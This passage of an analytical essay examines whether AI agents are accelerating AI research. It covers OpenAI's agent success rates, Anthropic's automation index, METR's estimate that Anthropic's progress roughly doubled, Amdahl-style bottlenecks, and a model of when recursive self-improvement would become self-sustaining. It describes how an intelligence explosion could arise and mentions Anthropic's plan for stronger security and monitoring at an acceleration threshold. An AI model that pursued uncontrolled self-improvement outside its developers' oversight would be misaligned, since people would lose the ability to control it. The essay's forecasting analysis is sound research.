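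Naam had more evidence than these four rates, because OpenAI sorted tasks into several bands and charted success in each by month. Success on short tasks is a far better guide to the 80% horizon than a line extended from long ones. His 16 minutes matches the calculated value for October only by coincidence, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and the calculated one doesn't. His estimate must have been lower before the adjustment, which suggests that agents fail at short tasks more often than either curve implies. If so, the steady slope overstates the 80% horizon, unless something other than ability causes many of those failures.

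### Requests that no agent could fulfil

One such cause is ambiguous or impossible requests. METR removes faulty tasks, but nobody screens a researcher's requests, and a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in the wrong program or to reproduce a result that was never real. Such requests fail however long the task is, so they limit the success rate no matter how much agents improve.

A limit of this kind hides progress more at an 80% success rate than at 50%. If a tenth of requests fail whatever the agent does, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to score 80% overall. As agents improve, impossible requests make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so the curve flattens even if agents keep improving at the same rate on everything else.

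The next table repeats the calculation from the two bands for different shares of hopeless requests, again letting the slope change between months. The horizons apply only to requests that an agent could in principle fulfil, which makes them more comparable with METR's.

| Share of hopeless requests | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
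| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

A moderate share of hopeless requests would therefore turn near-stagnation into substantial growth. Naam allowed for this and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He is clearly right about the size of the gap, because even 44 minutes is a small fraction of nine hours. But the trend is far more sensitive to the adjustment than the gap is, at least in this calculation.

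Errors in the estimated human times flatten the curve too. If some tasks in the longer band really take an hour and some in the shorter band take a day, the success rates of the two bands end up closer together than they should be. The 80% horizon then comes out too short. This could explain part of the low level, but it would explain the slow growth only if the estimates had become less accurate since March.

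### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure a change in ability alone. Different assignments could have raised or lowered the success rate.

OpenAI writes that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing tasks within a length band removes the effect of length, but a four-hour task in October may have been vaguer or more consequential than one in March. In that case, the agents improved more than the success rates show.

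But researchers also learn what their agents are good at. Between January and August, the use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. If agents always succeeded at 75% of such tasks and 35% of all others, increasing the share of these easier tasks from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 39% to 51% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large would account for about half of the 23-point rise in the two-to-four-hour band.

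Better delegation probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because benchmark scores also improved quickly over the same months, and nobody chooses benchmark tasks to suit the agent. OpenAI could separate the effect of better delegation from that of better models by giving each new model the same sample of requests from March, with the code as it stood then. Monthly success rates for each kind of work within each band would also help.

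The use of agents grew much faster than their success rates. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher with that many agents may start several on the same problem and keep the best result. If OpenAI counts each attempt separately, one good result and three abandoned ones would give a 25% success rate, even though the researcher got what she wanted.

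### How much of the gap is real

Some of the 33-fold gap at OpenAI may come from how METR measures task length, because it times people who are new to the code. Naam accepts that they could take up to ten times as long as people who know it. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of 3.3, which is less than two doublings and could easily come from messier work.

This correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates are for someone who knows the code. If they are for a competent person who is new to it, as METR's times are, the handicap explains none of the gap. An AI system that judges a task from the record of a session could plausibly be estimating the time for either person. In either case, a constant handicap can't explain a widening gap.

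The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain, because the nine-hour figure for OpenAI's models is a projection. At a 50% success rate, the comparison can use reported horizons instead, though it has to mix companies. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, 14 times the 51 minutes calculated for OpenAI's real work in March. Astra's horizon of a working week is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated for October. With a single slope for both months, the gap shrinks from about twentyfold to sixteenfold. Given how rough these horizons are, the gap at 50% seems to have stayed about the same.

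OpenAI's success rates also average over all the agents its researchers used, while a benchmark horizon is measured for one model at its best. The researchers were not always using the best model. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI lists shifts to more expensive models among the possible reasons spending rose in October. The average would then lag behind the best models by some months even if real and benchmark tasks were equally hard.

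Naam has shown that a benchmark horizon of several hours at 80% does not mean a researcher can hand over several hours of work and get it back finished four times out of five. Forecasters who assume it does are wrong by a wide margin. He has not shown that performance on real work is falling steadily further behind benchmark performance, because that claim rests on four months of data at the success level where hopeless requests and misjudged task lengths have the largest effect.

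### Anthropic's index

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released success rates in similar detail. Anthropic instead publishes the R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

According to The Rundown AI, leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude found why a data pipeline had broken, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The index weights each task by human working time, so a day-long job counts for more than a ten-minute one. It relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so a sceptic could reasonably want a person to re-rate a sample.

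Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are nearly twice as good. OpenAI's rate is the share of delegated tasks that agents completed successfully without intervention. Anthropic's rate is a share of all research work, including everything people kept for themselves, and it allows supervision.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a team with 100 equally long tasks might delegate the 20 easiest in the first month, and its agents might complete 16 of them alone. The success rate would be 80%, and agents would be doing 16% of the team's work. Six months later, the team might delegate 70 of its 100 tasks, and agents might complete 35. The success rate would have fallen to 50%, while the agents' share of the work would have risen to 35%.

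A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also needn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable, because the index counts a task only once Claude's share of the work passes a threshold. If Claude went from doing slightly less than half of many tasks to slightly more than half, they would all start to count at about the same time. The index would then jump after a fairly small improvement, even if it had hardly moved during much larger ones.

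The index also doesn't measure how long a task Claude can finish. Twenty-six per cent of the data-ordering project is about 43 hours. Claude could reach that share by leading 43 separate one-hour jobs, such as fixing scripts and restarting failed runs, while the researcher coordinated the month's work.

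## Whether reliable month-long work would be enough

In the last step of the five-step argument, agents have become reliable at month-long projects, so a company runs thousands of them, and the models they build do the next round of research even faster. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for this in 1965. He wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and disagree. In their economic models, an explosion might not follow even when AI does all the research, because new ideas get harder to find or because the research runs short of something AI can't supply.

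### The bottleneck formula

If agents do a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. The formula sets the old duration to 1, and the denominator is the new duration. If agents do 80% of a 100-hour job ten times faster, their part takes 8 hours instead of 80. The other 20 hours don't change, so the job takes 28 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

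| Share of the work agents do | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do a fifth of the work, making the agents another ten times faster adds only about a third to the overall speed. Raising the agents' share of the work from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speed. Month-long reliability would matter mainly because it raises that share, since people would no longer have to step in when agents fail or join their pieces of work together.

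The formula assumes a fixed project, but real research projects change. When analysis takes almost no time or effort, researchers can do far more of it and may learn from a small experiment what once required a large one, so the gain is larger than the formula predicts. The formula overstates the gain if agents produce so much that people spend more time checking than before.

Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for training runs to finish. Suppose that the runs in the data-ordering project take 120 hours of machine time, much of it overnight. An agent that works around the clock and does the other 137 hours of the job ten times faster would still need about 134 hours, or five and a half days, compared with a calendar month for the researcher. An infinitely fast agent would need five days. A company couldn't have saved time by starting every run on the first day, because the researcher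 had to see the first results before she could find the leaked test questions and repeat the runs.

### Scarce chips and the choice of experiments

A company could run a hundred such projects at once if it had enough chips, but experiments already use most of its chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. Agents need chips too, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

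How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If every result needs a fixed amount of both, more agents add nothing once all the chips are in use. A milder assumption, common in economics, is that each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Under the milder assumption, with labour's share at a third, ten times as much labour would multiply total research effort by the cube root of ten, or about 2.2. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used past changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

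When chips are the limit, choosing the right experiments matters more than preparing them quickly. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and 10 of them produce useful results. It gains nothing from agents that propose 10,000 experiments and code them all flawlessly. If it lets the agents choose which 100 to run and only 5 produce useful results, it has halved its progress. METR's time horizons barely measure the ability to choose experiments, and agents' judgement in open research is still weak, though it seems to be improving. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues count this comparison among the best evidence for acceleration. But it tested individual decisions, and someone who makes those well may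 still pick a poor line of research for the year.

### Acceleration without month-long agents

AI could speed up research before agents can reliably do month-long tasks, which would reverse the order in the five-step argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which presented evidence that this was happening at the company.

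According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

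The main published measurement is the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training between July and October. METR also draws on the interviews and on unpublished data in judging that the overall pace on well-specified tasks has about doubled. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

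If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR guesses, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure the AI Futures Project reached. Agents produced this speedup mostly as assistants. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, though it saw signs that such contributions would matter more soon. An assistant can speed up research without running a project. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that the company finds promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A person supplies the ideas and chooses which to pursue, and no single attempt has to last a month.

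Anthropic's employees think the effect on their own work is much larger. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic had published a similar fourfold estimate in April, and in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

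Under the bottleneck formula, the polls and METR's estimate could both be right. A twelvefold speed-up on 45% of the work, with the rest unchanged, makes the work as a whole 1.7 times as fast. Alternatively, people may overrate their tools, and the overall gain may have other causes.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR writes that much of it was open to several interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Outsiders can examine at least some of the evidence that the pace has increased, but not most of the evidence that AI is the cause.

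Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He adds that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

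Anthropic has a stake in this number because it has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger security and monitoring by then. Its August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the private data, only just below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic acknowledges in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that the threshold has now been crossed.

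### Rival explanations

Toby Ord accepts the test scores but interprets the trend differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After accounting for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility in the spring, and noted that progress might slow with later models once compute returned to its trend.

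Anthropic's later models are the best evidence against a single jump. The company's own estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord differently, arguing that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. That may be true, but readers would have to give weight to evidence they can't see.

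Naam's explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can hire people who know its rivals' methods and copy ideas that already work, so it improves faster than the leaders for a while without any help from AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were for the time, or because the company tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did.

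Any acceleration from catching up should also end once a company has caught up. Anthropic had some of the strongest public models in 2026 and still stronger ones in-house, so this explanation fits the start of the acceleration better than the latest part. Similarly, METR thinks hiring, new data and research breakthroughs could have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the catch-up explanation on public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli ended up convinced by the result.

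| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index, with them | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord's allowance for the larger training run | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

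Imas and Garicano point instead to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If METR is right to rule out training compute, the remaining inputs are experiments, salaries, data and running agents. The last of these fits both explanations. If a company runs ten times as many agents on its research, an economist counting inputs will record this as higher spending on compute, and METR will record it as heavier use of AI. The explanations differ only over spending that would have produced the same progress without agents, and no published figures separate that spending from the rest.

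Even the lower estimates imply some acceleration from AI. If research is going 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for only half of the increase, agents that can't yet be trusted with a month's work would be making research 1.2 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year and has since called METR's report a big update for him.

### How strong the feedback is

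AI could speed up research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. In an analysis published on 15 September, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI is enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in other inputs, such as human labour and training compute. The lead author works at METR. Their definition is stricter than requiring only that human input stops growing, because progress would also have to keep speeding up without more chips.

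Their test follows an improvement once around the loop. Better algorithms make more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress

Each pass through the loop produces a larger improvement than the last if the product is above one, but if it is below one, the improvements shrink and the effect dies away.

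The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given level of capability requires) divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about one. For the last term, the researchers measure capability in points on the Epoch index and algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, and get about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop is then self-sustaining if each extra point of capability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

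Nobody has measured that middle term properly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported in spring and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That comes to 9% per point, short of 15%. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research effort, so the true average is probably lower. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

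Nine per cent per point corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56, below the value of one at which the loop would sustain itself. Suppose that hiring and new chips raise capability by 10 points. Faster research eventually adds another 5.6 points, those add about 3.2 more, and the total approaches about 23. A company whose inputs keep growing could therefore more than double its pace while the loop stays below one, but the acceleration would fade once the inputs stopped growing. METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but that finding alone can't establish whether Anthropic's loop is.

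The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. The estimate of tripling each year covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5 to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. Putting these estimates into their formula, with research effort still tripling, gives the following loop strengths for the same 16 points of capability.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | If AI doubled research effort | If AI quadrupled it |
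|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The bottom right-hand cell would mean that the loop was already self-sustaining in mid-2026. It combines the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with an uplift described as doubtful in its own source, and it assumes that research effort grew no faster than before. If effort grew fivefold a year, which is possible given how much compute now goes to coding agents, that cell would fall to 0.81. The loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is thin for a calculation based on so little data.

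The recent trend is also hard to judge from the polls at Anthropic. A rise from fourfold in April to twelvefold in October would pass the 15% threshold if the models improved by about seven points in between, but it would be less than 8% per point if they improved by 15. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and agents, their algorithmic progress since 2024, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. These data would replace much of this guesswork.

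The loop's strength can also change over time, because AI may improve only some of the algorithms a model depends on. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Unless the other process also improves, the whole can never become more than twice as efficient. This is the same bottleneck formula, applied to the model being improved instead of the people doing the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures. They call the likely result a growth spurt, which stalls when the easy improvements run out.

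Many algorithmic improvements also help mainly in large training runs. If that continues, a company that automated all its research but stopped buying chips would keep finding better algorithms that it couldn't fully use. In practice this limit may keep rising, because more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. But that feedback loop depends on power stations, chip factories and customers, so it is slower than one that depends only on software.

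### What month-long reliability would change

Reliability on month-long projects is not enough for a self-sustaining loop. Agents that complete 98% of the month-long projects people assign them would still need somebody to choose the projects and enough chips to run them. Such reliability would be nearly enough if three other conditions held. The agents would have to choose projects about as well as the researchers they replaced. Extra thinking would have to make up for scarce experiments, or revenue would have to keep paying for more experiments. Each gain in capability would then have to add more than about 15% to research effort. A time horizon measures none of these conditions, and agents that could work unsupervised on whatever came up would meet only the first.

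Reliable month-long work is not necessary for acceleration either, unless METR has badly misjudged its evidence. A self-sustaining loop could also start without it, because the condition for such a loop depends on how much research effort a more capable model adds, whether by running whole projects or by helping people with many small tasks.

Keeping such a loop going is harder, because agents would have to keep taking over the work that people still do. As long as people have to do a fifth of the research, it can't go more than five times as fast, and near that limit a better model barely speeds it up. Some of the remaining work will be impossible to split into short pieces and check, such as following an experiment for weeks and noticing that the plan no longer makes sense. If that work is a small part of research, or if better checks can shrink it, agents with much shorter horizons could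 still speed up research a lot. If it is a large part, the loop will stall until agents can do it reliably.
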